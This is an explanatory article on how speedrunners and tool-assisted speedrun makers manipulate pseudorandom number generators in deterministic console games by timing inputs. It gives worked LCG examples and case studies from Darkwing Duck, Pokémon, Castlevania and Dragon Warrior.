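# Manipulating Pseudorandom Number Generators Through Input Timing in Deterministic Games

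## How a deterministic game produces random numbers

Random number generator (RNG) manipulation, also called luck manipulation or RNG abuse, is the practice of choosing or timing button presses in a video game so that seemingly random events turn out as the player wants. It is possible because older consoles have no source of true randomness. A game computes its "random" events from a number in memory, and the player's inputs affect what that number is when the game uses it.

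In *Darkwing Duck* (1992), a platform game for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), for example, enemies sometimes drop an item when they die. An animation in the luck manipulation guide on TASVideos, a website that collects speedruns built with software tools, shows the player waiting one frame longer each time and getting a different item. A frame is one update of the game's picture and logic, and it lasts about a sixtieth of a second.

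Players who took the program apart found that it keeps a jumble of bits in four bytes of memory and rotates them one place to the right on every frame. When an enemy dies, the program adds two of the bytes together to get a sum from 0 to 255. If the sum is below 128, nothing drops. Otherwise the program divides the sum by 32 and uses the remainder to pick from a list of 32 items. A sum of 131 leaves a remainder of 3, which selects a large gas container, a type of ammunition. A sum of 132 leaves 4, which selects a diamond. Only three of the 32 entries are large gas containers, so 12 of the 256 possible sums produce one. If the enemy dies one frame later, the bits have moved again, so the sum is different and the drop may be too.

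### Why the same inputs give the same game

A system is deterministic if the same inputs always lead to the same outputs. A console game is deterministic because it is a list of instructions that a processor carries out in order. If the memory starts with the same contents and the player holds the same buttons on the same frames, the processor produces the same pictures, enemy movements and item drops.

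Entropy, meaning unpredictability from outside the program, could break the repetition. According to Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity*, many consoles have no external source of entropy, so the same series of button presses from power-on leads to the same situation every time, even in games that appear to contain randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about the Atari 2600, whose games researchers use to train and test learning agents.

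Repeating the same inputs usually does not require pressing each button at exactly the same instant. Almost all console games check the controller once per frame, according to the TASVideos glossary, and at 60 frames a second a frame lasts 16.67 milliseconds. Two presses that fall between the same two checks have the same effect, even if they are several milliseconds apart. A player's whole performance can therefore be recorded as a list of which buttons were down on each frame.

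A game repeats the same random numbers only if its starting condition is identical, including the contents of any uncleared memory it uses. The forum thread *Console De-Verified* concerns a game that initializes its random number generator from working memory it has never cleared. The contents of that memory after power-on vary between consoles, and even on one console they can depend on which game was played before. An emulator, a program that reproduces a console on a computer, fills the memory in a standard way at startup, so a recorded list of inputs works every time. On a real console, the same list will probably fail unless someone prepares the memory first. In more modern consoles, optical disc drives are another source of nondeterminism.

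### Generator, state and seed

A pseudorandom number generator (RNG) is a fixed procedure that computes each stored number from the previous one, producing a sequence that looks random. The generator's state is the number or numbers it holds at a given moment, which determine all later output. The initial state is called the seed. An advance is one step from the current state to the next. A draw occurs when the game reads a value from the generator to decide an event, such as whether an enemy drops an item.

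Advances and draws need not happen together. A generator can advance on every frame while the game draws from it once a minute. The next section explains how to find out which arrangement a particular game uses. Some games use a table of prepared numbers instead of a formula and read through it in order, so the state is the current position in the table.

Among the generators that do use a formula, the linear congruential generator (LCG) is the easiest to follow. It multiplies the state by a constant *a*, adds a second constant *c*, divides by a third constant *m* and keeps the remainder:

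*X*ₙ₊₁ = (*a* · *X*ₙ + *c*) mod *m*

A toy version with *a* = 5, *c* = 3 and *m* = 16 is small enough to work out by hand. Let the seed be 0. Then 5 × 0 + 3 = 3, so the next state is 3. After that, 5 × 3 + 3 = 18, and 18 divided by 16 leaves 2. Next comes 5 × 2 + 3 = 13, and then 5 × 13 + 3 = 68, which leaves 4. The complete sequence is

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and the next advance leads back to 0, where everything begins again. Each number from 0 to 15 turns up exactly once per cycle.

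Suppose a game uses this generator for an item with a one in four chance of dropping. Four of the sixteen states have to count as a success, and a natural rule is that the item drops if the state is 12 or more. Suppose also that the generator starts at 0 on frame 0 and advances once per frame, and that the game draws a number when the enemy dies.

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
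|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Item | – | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |

Someone who kills enemies at haphazard moments will get the item about a quarter of the time, as the designer intended. But the frame of the kill determines the result, so a kill on frame 12 always produces the item and a kill on frame 11 never does. The successful frames are unevenly spaced, with one at frame 3 and three in a row at 12, 13 and 14, so a player who knows the table would aim for the group of three.

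A different seed starts the game at another point on the same circle. From a seed of 13, the states run 13, 4, 7, 6 and so on, and the item drops on frames 0, 9, 10 and 11. Some games use a fixed seed. The seed in *Pokémon Emerald* is always zero, according to Scientific American's *These math tricks can make rare Pokémon appear out of nowhere*. Other games take the seed from a counter that runs during the opening menus, or from the time on the console's clock.

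The toy's numbers also alternate between even and odd, a known weakness of LCGs whose modulus is a power of two. TASVideos recommends looking for this alternation as a quick way to recognise such a generator. The remainders on division by 4 also follow a fixed cycle of 0, 3, 2, 1. If the item dropped whenever that remainder was 0, it would still drop one time in four, but on exactly every fourth frame. Designers who know about the problem use only the upper digits of the state. The rule "12 or more" does this because it depends only on the two highest binary digits. TASVideos documents that *Pokémon Ruby*, *Sapphire* and *Emerald* also decide their random events from the top half of the state, an LCG value of 32 binary digits.

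Some real generators are less even than the toy one. *Hagane*, an action game for the Super Nintendo, keeps its state in two bytes, which can hold 65,536 combinations. According to the SDA Knowledge Base's *Random Number Generators*, a wiki page for speedrunners who play by hand, the generator returns to its starting state after only 1,558 advances. One boss uses the last two binary digits of the value to pick among four attack patterns. Over the full cycle, the patterns come up 26.64, 24.71, 25.16 and 23.49 percent of the time, and the rarest is the one that leaves the boss open to attack.

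### Playing back a list of inputs

Determinism lets players retry a random event from exactly the same starting point. They can do this with a savestate, a stored copy of the machine's entire state from which play can resume exactly. Because the copy includes the generator's state, loading it and pressing the same buttons on the same frames produces the same item. Loading it and waiting one frame longer shows what the next frame would have produced.

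A tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) is a list of inputs that its makers build frame by frame with an emulator and that a machine then plays back. In a real-time run, a person plays at normal speed without savestates. A TAS file usually contains little more than the buttons pressed on each frame. In *Submission #1673*, AnS and Randil (2007) finished *Darkwing Duck* in 39,570 frames, or just under eleven minutes, and replaced some stretch of their recording 94,129 times. In *Submission #7523*, DreamYao, J.Y and aiqiyou (2022) finished in 38,650 frames, with 221,816 replacements.

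Playing back a TAS is an open-loop process, in which a machine carries out a fixed list of actions without checking the results. If an enemy turned left instead of right, the playback would continue with the same buttons and the character would probably run into it. TAS makers call this a desync. A person at a controller normally plays closed-loop, choosing each action based on what is on the screen, and can recover from a surprise. TAS makers also work closed-loop while building the list, since they watch the result of each attempt and revise.

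If a recorded list of button presses can finish a game without reacting to it, the game is probably deterministic, because every enemy and item drop has to come out as it did during recording, over tens of thousands of frames. An emulator could in principle achieve this through some quirk of its own, so playback on the original hardware is a stronger test. In that test, a device plugged into the controller port sends the recorded presses in place of a gamepad. TASVideos (2007) links to a replay of AnS and Randil's run on an actual Famicom, the Japanese version of the NES. Machado and colleagues point out that a learning agent can score highly in a deterministic Atari game in the same way, by memorising a good sequence of actions, and that this is unlikely to work where the situation can't be reproduced exactly.

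### Two ways for an input to change the outcome

An input can change when a draw happens, as in the toy game when the player kills the enemy on frame 12 instead of frame 11. The generator goes through the same states on the same frames either way, and the player only chooses when the game reads from it. This method requires a generator that advances by itself as time passes.

An input can also change the state. Suppose every shot into a wall in the toy game produces a puff of smoke, and the game takes one extra value from the generator to decide the puff's shape. If the player kills the enemy on frame 10 without having shot a wall, the generator is in state 10 and the player gets nothing. If the player has already fired two shots into a wall, the generator is in state 12, and a kill on the same frame produces the item.

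In *How exactly does Luck Manipulation work?*, a forum thread for beginners, Patashu draws the same contrast. If the generator counts frames, the player has to arrive earlier or later. If it advances only on request, the player has to use up more or fewer values. *Hagane* uses the second kind, so waiting alone has no effect. In an example from the SDA Knowledge Base, the 92nd and 104th values after the start both yield a bomb. Killing a bird uses 82 values, because of the explosion and other effects, and small events nearby use 4 more. A sword-carrying enemy uses 6, which brings the total to 92, enough for the first of the two bombs. Two more sword enemies bring it to 104. The player doesn't need a stopwatch, but does have to kill the right enemies in the right order.

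Some games also feed button presses into the generator. *Super Punch-Out!!*, a boxing game for the Super Nintendo, uses them as seeds. In these games, a press can alter later events even if it has no visible effect at the time. According to TASVideos, this means manipulation takes almost no time, although the number of possible inputs makes the best one harder to find.

In *Darkwing Duck*, the generator's bits rotate on every frame, so the timing of a kill matters. Each kill also writes its sum back into one of the generator's bytes, which affects what the next enemy drops. A player who needs ammunition from a particular enemy can therefore often get it without waiting in front of that enemy, by killing an earlier one slightly sooner or later or by leaving it alive. The earlier enemy should preferably be one whose own item would have landed out of reach anyway. Jump height affects the bytes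 only if it changes the frame on which something dies or on which a shooting enemy, which draws from the same generator, comes onto the screen.

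## Finding out when a game draws its random numbers and what changes them

Players who manipulate item drops in *Darkwing Duck* already know how its generator works, but in an unfamiliar game a runner first has to find out where the seed comes from, when the generator advances, which generator decides the event they want to control, and when the game draws the number. A runner who gets one of these wrong can spend hours varying inputs that have no effect on the result.

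### Where the seed comes from

The easiest case is a game that always starts from the same seed. *Golden Sun*, a role-playing game for the Game Boy Advance, sets its generators to 0 at every reset, according to the blog post *guaranteed to be random* (2013). *The Minish Cap*, a Zelda game for the same console, also always starts from the same seed, but ZeldaSpeedRuns' *General Info* adds that its generator advances on every frame of the title screen, so its state depends on how long the player stays there.

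Some games reset the generator to its starting value during play. On the Super Nintendo, *Aladdin* does this when the player dies, and *The Magical Quest Starring Mickey Mouse* does it at every new stage, according to *Fred's game tech articles* (2025), a site that documents generators its author has taken apart. TASVideos points out that if the seed resets between levels, a TAS maker can cut and paste the inputs for a whole level, because earlier events don't change its random numbers. *Castlevania: Aria of Sorrow* sets the same value whenever a player starts a new game or loads a save. According to Castlevania Speedrunning's *AoS/RNG manipulation*, real-time runners in some rooms can load the save and then perform a rehearsed series of movements that brings the generator to a value that gives them the item they want.

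Other games compute the seed from the save file. *Dragon Warrior III* uses the save's checksum, a number the game calculates to detect damaged data. On a fresh cartridge the seed is always 15,655, according to vaxherd's *Random numbers in Dragon Warrior III*. Nintendo DS games often use the owner's profile stored on the console, and games on consoles with a clock can use the current time. *Pokémon Black 2* combines the time with the buttons held and other data.

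A game may also set its seed more than once. *Pokémon Emerald* starts with a seed of zero, but in a new game it sets a second seed when the player leaves the screen for naming the character. It takes this seed from a very fast hardware counter that starts when the naming screen opens. The same value becomes the character's ID number, so the player can read the seed on the status screen.

The least convenient seeds come from measurements such as the exact time the program took to process a frame. TASVideos says there is little to do in these cases except try every possible path, although changing the processor's workload, for example by leaving more enemies alive, tends to cause larger changes.

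### How the generator advances

Many games advance the generator once per frame. In *Castlevania: Symphony of the Night*, item drops depend on a generator that advances every frame whatever the player does, so the player can change a drop only by waiting. If an event succeeds on one frame in 16, a TAS maker who tries each frame in turn waits 15 frames on average, or a quarter of a second. For a one-in-a-thousand event, the average wait is nearly 17 seconds. Castlevania Speedrunning's *SOTN/RNG Manipulation* calls this generator virtually impossible for a human to manipulate, except that the Saturn version resets it to the same value when the player loads a save, which could let players get rare drops near a save room.

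Other generators, such as the one in *Hagane*, advance only when the game draws a number. Patashu explains in *How exactly does Luck Manipulation work?* that *Castlevania: Dawn of Sorrow*, for the Nintendo DS, also works this way. The game draws one number to choose the sound each time the hero, Soma, grunts, and many enemy attacks draw numbers too. The maker of a TAS that collects every soul in the game reports on TASVideos that the fastest way of moving draws no random numbers, so the maker adds attack presses to the movement pattern to advance the generator.

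If a generator advances only when the game uses a random number, the time needed to manipulate it depends on whether the player has a quick action that uses one. In *The Minish Cap*, a sword slash or a roll advances the generator once, and the running boots advance it four times for each puff of dust as Link starts to run. In *Dragon Warrior III* and *Chrono Trigger*, almost nothing the player can do at will advances it. TASVideos calls such generators the hardest to manipulate, because the player must first perform another action that requires a random number, which often takes time. Other generators also advance on ordinary actions that involve no chance. According to the SDA Knowledge Base, some role-playing games advance the generator with every step, even where no enemy can appear.

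In a third group, the player's input changes the state itself. *Mega Man 2*, whose code a TASVideos page reproduces, updates its state on every frame. It first combines the old state with the fractional part of the hero's horizontal position by exclusive or, which flips each binary digit of the state where the fraction has a 1. It then adds a frame counter and halves the result. The game tracks position in steps finer than a pixel, and the fraction depends only on how the player has moved.

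Suppose the state is 64 and the frame counter is 20. With a fraction of 0, the sum is 84 and the new state is 42. A fraction of 16 turns the 64 into 80, so the sum is 100 and the new state is 50. An enemy that dies when the state is 42 drops nothing, but one that dies when it is 50 drops a small weapon refill. The player may therefore get a better drop by walking to the same spot slightly differently, without waiting for a better number. The rarest drop, an extra life, still requires one particular value out of 128.

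The fourth kind depends on processor timing. After *Castlevania II: Simon's Quest* finishes its work for a frame, it repeatedly adds the frame counter to a one-byte state until the next frame begins. According to Fred's game tech articles, this happens between 0 and roughly 2,000 times per frame, depending on how busy the processor was. If the frame counter is 7 and the loop runs 1,200 times, it adds 8,400, which changes the state by 208, the remainder after dividing by 256. One more pass makes the change 215. A button press that takes a few extra instructions to handle can therefore change the outcome even if the screen looks the same. *Dragon View*, a Super Nintendo game, instead adds the position at which the console is currently drawing the picture, so the exact moment within the frame matters. The Game Boy Pokémon games read a counter of processor cycles.

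Such manipulation can take no extra time, but a person can rarely control the result, and a TAS maker has to find it by trial. Some frames are exceptions. When the frame counter in *Simon's Quest* is 128, adding it to the state can only switch the state between two values, however often the loop runs. The first *Castlevania* also has an idle loop at the end of each frame and a generator that depends on the frame count. Castlevania Speedrunning notes that its value becomes very predictable on certain frames, probably for a similar reason. Players can limit the white skeletons to a few attack patterns, or sometimes to one, by losing a set number of frames before they meet them.

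Many games combine these methods or switch between them. The first *Final Fantasy* advances its generator constantly while the player gives orders to the party, but after the last order it advances only when the game uses a number, so a delay helps only before that order. *Suikoden II* advances its generator on request for a certain period and then once per frame. In *Pokémon Ruby*, *Sapphire* and *Emerald*, the generator advances once per frame outside battle and in menus, and twice per frame while the battlefield is visible. In the Battle Frontier, an area of *Emerald* devoted to special battles, it advances only when the game calculates damage or chooses the opponent's move, according to Glitch City's *Luck manipulation (Generation III)*. A runner therefore has to repeat the test in each situation.

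### Several generators, and tables instead of formulas

Runners who know what advances a generator still have to check that it determines the event they want to change. *Golden Sun* keeps two numbers, which TASVideos' *Golden Sun Any% TAS* calls the general random number and the battle random number. Each advances only when the game needs a value from it, so a player can't get a critical hit by using up general random numbers. Many role-playing games for the NES also had two generators. The arcade game *Dungeons & Dragons: Tower of Doom* has a state of eight numbers, and each part of the program appears to read from its own fixed place among them.

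*Final Fantasy VII* uses a separate generator for its battles, which takes its numbers from a table instead of a formula. Final Fantasy VII Speedrun Wiki's *Battle RNG* prints the table of 256 numbers, which begins 99, 6, 240, 35. Some random-looking events in battle don't use this generator. A runner who has the table and knows the current position can read off the next numbers without deriving a formula. Finding out which actions move the position is as much work as with any other generator.

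Knowing the right generator can also show that a goal is impossible. In *Mega Man Battle Network*, players wanted the Howitzer A chip. The game draws two numbers in immediate succession when the player picks up certain hidden items. For this chip, the first must be even and the second must leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 16. The digits that make the first number even rule out that remainder in the second, so no choice of timing yields the chip.

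### When the game draws

A game can decide an outcome well before showing it. The standard example is the Quick Claw, an item in the Pokémon games that sometimes lets a slower Pokémon attack first. A TAS maker whose Pokémon holds one might delay choosing the attack by one frame, then two, then three, and find that the Pokémon always goes second.

According to TASVideos, *Ruby*, *Sapphire* and *Emerald* draw the number that decides whether the Quick Claw works before the battle menu appears, so delaying in the menu does not change it. The game advances the generator three times on a single frame and stores the upper half of the last value, which it reads only when the player selects a move. The Quick Claw works if this number, which ranges from 0 to 65,535, is below 13,107. That is a one in five chance, though the general guide on the same website gives one in four.

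The *All Gens Past Gens Research Thread* on the Pokémon forum Smogon traces the same mechanism in *Emerald*'s program code. The game draws a new number at the start of the battle, right before the first turn, and at the end of each turn. Every Pokémon on the field shares that number, so if both partners in a double battle hold a Quick Claw, it works for both or for neither.

The player therefore has to change the timing during the previous turn, for example by waiting before closing a message. TASVideos recommends medium text speed for this. At fast speed, many messages run at a fixed rate without waiting for a button, so the player cannot delay them.

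Knowledge of one game doesn't necessarily apply to the next. According to TASVideos, *Gold*, *Silver* and *Crystal*, the Pokémon games of the previous generation, draw the random number for Quick Claw when the player selects the attack. They choose an enemy trainer's move before the menu appears, but a wild Pokémon's move after the player has chosen.

The puzzle game *Puyo Puyo* also draws the random numbers for its first pieces early. In *Luck manipulation question*, Jungon tried to change these pieces and found that inputs had an effect only if they came more than 14 frames before the playing screen appeared.

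TASVideos advises finding a hidden draw by searching backwards through the recording. The TAS maker returns to a point before the result, changes an input, and plays forward again. If the result stays the same, the maker goes further back and tries again, until a change alters the result. The draw lies between the point of that change and the previous point tried.

A single attempt at each point isn't enough, because a changed input can change the random number without changing the result. With the Quick Claw, four out of five numbers don't activate the item. Even if the draw is still ahead, ten different delays will all fail about 11 percent of the time, and twenty will all fail about 1 percent of the time. The rarer the wanted result, the more attempts a runner needs before concluding that the game has already drawn the number.

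When several draws happen with no chance for input in between, the timing of one button press determines them all. In *Ruby* and *Sapphire*, the game draws the number for a critical hit a few frames after announcing the attack, and the number for damage variation three frames later. The generator advances by a fixed amount between the two draws, so a runner who wants both a critical hit and high damage has to find one frame that leads to both.

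### Results that follow a counter

Some events look random but don't involve a generator. TASVideos calls this "fake RNG" and gives the exact tick of a game timer or the exact position of a character as typical causes. According to Patashu, everything that looks random in *Super Mario Bros. 2*, including whether the boss Birdo fires, depends on the number of frames since power-on, modulo 256. According to Castlevania Speedrunning, the bat boss, the birds and the mummies in the first *Castlevania* follow patterns that depend only on the hero's position and the number of frames since the screen began. The white skeletons do use the generator.

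In the original *Legend of Zelda* (1986), whether an enemy drops anything is random, but the kind of item depends on a counter. The counter starts at 0 when the player turns on the console, goes up by one with every kill, and runs from 0 to 9. Each type of enemy belongs to a group with its own list of items, and one group never drops anything. In an example from ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Item Drops Chart*, a player who first kills a red Darknut, a type of knight, gets a bomb or nothing. Killing two bats then raises the counter to 3 but yields nothing, and a skeleton killed next drops five rupees, the game's currency, or nothing.

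A second counter removes the remaining randomness. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Forced Item Drops* explains that it counts kills since an enemy last hit Link, the hero. If the enemy is of a type that can drop items, the tenth kill always produces five rupees, or a bomb if Link used one for the kill. Under the same condition, the sixteenth always produces a fairy, which restores health. If the sixteenth enemy can't drop items, the player loses the fairy and has to take a hit before trying for another.

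A runner who needs bombs can therefore kill eight bats and a Darknut, and then use a bomb on another Darknut. This doesn't require frame-exact timing, but the runner has to plan the order of enemies and avoid getting hit. The sequel, *Zelda II*, uses a simpler rule in which every sixth enemy drops an item, according to StrategyWiki.

### Watching the state in memory

Emulators built for making a TAS can display the console's memory, and reading it is a faster way to answer most of these questions than trial and error. The hard part is finding the generator's state among many thousands of bytes.

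The maker of a TAS of the Game Boy Advance game *Shaman King 2* described one method on TASVideos. After noticing that attacking changed what a boss did next, the maker made two recordings that were identical except for one attack. The generator's state had to be stored among the memory addresses that held different values in the two recordings at the same later frame.

To narrow the list, the maker loaded the first recording, locked half of these addresses at their current values, and switched to the second. If the boss then behaved as it had in the first recording, the state was in the locked half; otherwise it was in the other half. Each repetition halves the list, so a thousand candidates would take about ten rounds.

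Once the maker knew the address, they set a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, to stop the game whenever it wrote to that address. The game stopped inside the routine that computes the generator's next state. The maker copied this routine into a script that displays the upcoming values and counts how many steps the generator has moved since the previous frame.

If the count rises by one on every frame while the character stands still, the generator advances by itself. If it stays at zero until the character swings a sword, the player can use the swing to advance the generator. A sudden rise above the normal rate shows where the game is making a random decision. In *Ruby* and *Sapphire*, the count would rise by three instead of the usual two on one frame just before the battle menu opens, and the extra advance is the Quick Claw draw.

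### Recognising a linear congruential generator

A runner who can see the state but has not yet read the code can look for a common sign of an LCG, a state that alternates between odd and even. This happens when the modulus is a power of two and both the multiplier and the added constant are odd. Multiplying an odd state by the odd multiplier gives an odd number, and adding the odd constant makes it even. An even state stays even when multiplied, and adding the constant makes it odd.

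Alternation between odd and even numbers is only a clue, because a plain frame counter alternates too. If the game advances its generator twice per frame, a runner who looks once per frame sees only odd or only even numbers. Several early Capcom games for the Super Nintendo, including *Super Ghouls 'n Ghosts*, multiply the state by 259 and add nothing, so a state that starts out odd stays odd. In games that use only the upper digits, the runner has to look at the whole stored state to see the alternation.

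A more reliable test is to overwrite the generator's state. In the forum thread *How to determine the formula for a random number generator?*, Kuwaga suggests setting the state to 0 and letting the generator advance exactly once. The multiplication gives zero, so the result is the added constant. Starting from 1 instead gives the multiplier plus the constant. In *Shaman King 2*, the two results would be 12,345 and 1,103,527,590, and their difference, 1,103,515,245, is the multiplier.

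It helps to test a third value as well, because two can fit the wrong formula. ALAKTORN, a speedrunner in the same discussion, reports that *Advance Wars: Dual Strike* replaces the state s with (s + 1)(4s + 1) mod 2³⁰. This turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 10, which fits an LCG with a multiplier of 9 and a constant of 1. That LCG would turn 2 into 19, but the game turns it into 27.

The overwriting test requires an action that advances the generator by a single step, such as moving the cursor one square diagonally in *Advance Wars*. If no such action exists, three consecutive states are enough to find the multiplier and the added constant, provided that the modulus is known and the generator is a well-chosen LCG. The constant cancels out when one state is subtracted from the next, so each difference is the previous difference times the multiplier. The toy generator from the first section starts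 0, 3, 2. The differences are 3 and −1, and −1 equals 15 modulo 16. The multiplier must turn 3 into 15, so it is 5. The first step goes from 0 to 3, so the constant is 3.

Games often share these constants because many programmers used the same published formula. The pair in *Shaman King 2* also appears in *Tenchu* and *Paper Mario: The Thousand-Year Door*. Searching a game's code for these numbers can help find the generator.

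Many home-made generators, which shift and combine bits, have no such weaknesses. The sixth, seventh and eighth *Fire Emblem* games, for instance, compute each number from the previous three. Posters in the thread recommend reading the program's code in these cases. If the sequence is always the same, a runner can also record as many numbers as the run will need, in order, without working out the formula.

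## Choosing the right input with savestates and search

A runner who knows when a game draws its random numbers still has to find the input that gives the wanted result and loses the least time. TAS makers do this by trial and error. They reload a savestate from shortly before the draw and change one thing each time, such as the frame of a button press. TASVideos gives the example of a boss that fires a projectile seven times out of eight, which slows the game down, and otherwise makes a harmless jump. The maker keeps reloading and varying the input until the boss jumps.

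Suppose the player in the toy game from the first section reaches the enemy on frame 4. Kills on frames 4 to 11 yield nothing and a kill on frame 12 yields the item, so the search succeeds on the ninth try, with a delay of eight frames. Changing another input may shorten the delay. If the player can shoot a wall on the way without slowing down, the puff of smoke uses one value from the generator, and a kill on frame 11 yields the item.

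The first successful try is not always the fastest, because results take different amounts of time to play out. In the TASVideos notes for a TAS of *Pokémon LeafGreen*, its maker, UnopenedClosure, measured the message that announces a critical hit at 79 frames, or 1.3 seconds. A critical hit deals extra damage, but it wastes time if the player doesn't need it. TAS makers therefore compare their tries at a later point that every try reaches, such as the first frame after the battle.

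### The average number of tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how earlier tries went, and let *E* be the average number of tries needed. The first try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the maker then needs another *E* tries on average. Therefore *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. If the first try adds no delay and each later try means waiting one frame longer, the average delay is 1/*p* − 1 frames.

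An event with a 1/16 chance takes an average delay of 15 frames if each frame gives a new random result. Several such events in a row are much harder to get if one button press determines them all, because their probabilities multiply. In an example from TASVideos, three 1/16 events have a combined chance of 1/4,096. If the maker can delay before each event, they can search for each one separately, and the delays only add up.

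| How the maker searches | Average number of tries | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| All three events at once | 4,096 | 4,095 frames (68 seconds) |
| One event, then the other two together | 272 | 270 frames (4.5 seconds) |
| One event at a time | 48 | 45 frames (0.75 seconds) |

To split a chain in this way, the maker needs an input that affects the generator between two draws. In *LeafGreen*, a critical hit and maximum damage each have a chance of 1/16. As in *Ruby* and *Sapphire*, a delay before the attack moves both draws together, so the average wait for both results is 255 frames. UnopenedClosure found that the player can open the help menu between the two draws. The battle stops while the menu is open, but the generator keeps advancing, so the player can control the damage separately by choosing when to leave the menu. Using the menu adds at least 20 frames. Even if each half of the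 search took the full 15 frames on average, the total would be about 50.

In the first Pokémon games, for the Game Boy, the timing of a button press strongly affects the random numbers, and how long the button is held has a weaker effect. According to TASVideos, changing the length of the press usually keeps a critical hit but changes its damage. A maker can therefore time the press to get a critical hit, then vary its length to adjust the damage.

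Inputs that take no extra time also shorten the wait. If ten different harmless inputs are available on every frame, the maker gets ten tries per frame and the average delay falls to about a tenth. In the *Pokémon Yellow* run described in *Submission #6023*, TiKevin83 (2018) varied the walking path, the timing of menu openings and attack choices, and the speed of the text, which slows slightly if the player presses buttons while it prints. One battle needed a critical hit with high damage, an enemy miss with a 1 in 256 chance, and another critical hit with the highest of 39 damage values. TiKevin83 estimates the chance of all three at about 1 in 400,000. Waiting for all three at once, with one try per frame, would take nearly two hours on average, longer than the whole run of 1:36:42.

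### When tries are not independent

A generator's output only resembles independent chance, sometimes poorly. For example, if the toy game's item drops on exactly every fourth frame, the formula gives an average wait of 3 frames, but the real average is 1.5 and the longest is 3.

Regularity can also make the search fail. The hidden stats of the first Pikachu in *Pokémon Yellow* depend on a hardware counter that repeatedly runs from 0 to 255. For one glitch, the maker of a ten-minute TAS needs the counter to be at 151, 152, 167, 168 or 169. According to notes on TASVideos, the counter advances by about 18.3 per frame while the player stays on one map, so nearly the same values recur every 14 frames. Once 14 delays have failed, trying a fifteenth gains little. Changing the time spent on earlier maps breaks the cycle, because loading a new map switches the screen off for a varying length of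 time.

The generator in *Dragon Warrior III* advances only when the game needs a number. Brown notes in *TAS of Dragon Warrior 3* that the timing of a battle command has no effect. The same action always leads to the same enemy actions, and only a different action changes them, so repeating an attack a frame later gives the same result. Delaying the input also changes nothing if the game has already drawn the number, as with the Quick Claw.

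### Computing the results in advance

Trial and error requires no knowledge of the generator, and TASVideos advises makers to consider how often they would use that knowledge before they disassemble a game. For a single boss or bonus stage, trying inputs by hand is usually quicker. Computing the results is worthwhile if the run repeatedly depends on the same kind of draw, or if the wanted result is so rare that finding it by reloading savestates would take days.

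After wasting about 1,000 re-records in one night on the last battle of *Dragon Warrior*, an NES role-playing game, Acmlm used a debugger to find the routine that produces random values, checked how the game uses them, and wrote a program that does the same calculations. The program took the two bytes of the generator's state at the moment the player selects the spell Hurt and listed the frames on which the spell would work. In one example, waiting until frame 44 gives 5 points of damage, 67 gives 8, 118 gives 9, and 142 gives 10. Frame 123 also gives 9 but wakes the sleeping enemy. Acmlm could then plan the whole battle from such lists, weighing, for example, 24 more frames of waiting against one more point of damage.

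The best method depends on the kind of generator. If the generator advances once per frame, TASVideos recommends a script that tries each delay in turn. If button presses change the generator, there are too many possible inputs to try, so TASVideos recommends exact calculation instead. For a generator that advances only on request, it suggests a database of the results that follow from each state. If the generator depends on processor timing, a program that tries many inputs on the emulator is often the only practical choice.

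MrWint used a program to produce an entire run of *Pokémon Blue* with that last approach. Whenever the program needed a particular result, it tried random button presses on frames where a press doesn't slow the game down, according to a reply in TASVideos' *I'm having trouble grasping RNG manipulation in Pokemon Blue*. The run's notes on TASVideos list 65,013,101 re-records in about 80 hours of computing. MrWint adds that a person would probably have needed fewer to get equally good luck.

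### The Dragon Warrior run

According to TASVideos' *Dragon Warrior*, the fastest run of the game without a memory-corrupting glitch is RationalMonkey's *Submission #6535* (2019), which takes 16 minutes and 59 seconds. It builds on Acmlm's 2010 run of 17:47. In the game, the hero walks across a map, meets enemies at random and fights them by choosing commands from a menu.

According to Acmlm's notes on TASVideos, the generator advances whenever the game needs a random value and whenever it reads the controller. While the game waits for a command, it reads the controller once per frame, so each frame of delay before an attack gives a new result. While it prints text or moves the hero between squares, it doesn't read the controller. If the player pauses on the map, the game reads the controller in a loop and the generator advances 86 or 87 times per frame.

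The makers avoid enemies by pausing just before a step that would start a battle, which can move the generator to a better number. The shortest possible pause takes 3 frames. In *Submission #6525*, RationalMonkey (2019) wrote a program that shows how many steps the hero can take from a given point before the next battle. If that is too few, lengthening an earlier pause by a frame or two, or waiting one frame on a staircase, is often faster than adding another pause. The makers can also split a pause of five frames or more into two, which takes one more frame and skips one or two more random numbers.

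RationalMonkey could not predict whether a given pause frame would skip 86 or 87 numbers, so the program had to follow many possible continuations. Some of the paths it found were impossible in the game. Acmlm and RationalMonkey note that ending a pause partway through a frame would give much finer control. A TASVideos commenter pointed to an emulator that accepts such input.

When a battle starts, the game randomly picks the enemy's hit points, and earlier runs manipulated these to be as low as possible. Whether lower hit points are worth waiting for depends on the rest of the battle. A goldman, an enemy that carries a lot of gold, dies in two hits only if its hit points and the damage are both perfect, and Acmlm judged that waiting for this would take too long.

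The player gets a critical hit by scrolling through the battle menu and attacking on one particular frame. Critical hits matter most against metal slimes, which are worth so much experience that killing one fewer would leave the hero 105 points short of level 7. The choice of attack depends on what else has to happen. In the first of RationalMonkey's two runs, one goldman also had to yield the maximum gold, so it was better to finish it with Hurt, which always works on goldmen. The second run needed less gold, so RationalMonkey could look for a critical hit, which takes less time than the spell.

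The makers also let enemies kill the hero, because he then reappears at the castle. In the second run, RationalMonkey walks him through an extra patch of swamp to bring him down to 10 hit points, so that a single enemy attack can kill him. This saves 4 seconds, partly because more attacks are now strong enough to kill him, which raises the probability *p* and shortens the wait for one of them.

The last boss, the Dragonlord, required the most delay. In Acmlm's earlier run of 19:31, Hurt had a 1/16 chance of working on the dragon and a 1/8 chance of doing maximum damage, and the sleeping dragon had a 2/3 chance of staying asleep. The chance of all three together is 1/192, so getting them takes an average wait of 191 frames, or 3.2 seconds, for each casting. Acmlm reports waits of about 3 seconds and still had to accept slightly less than the maximum damage on some turns.

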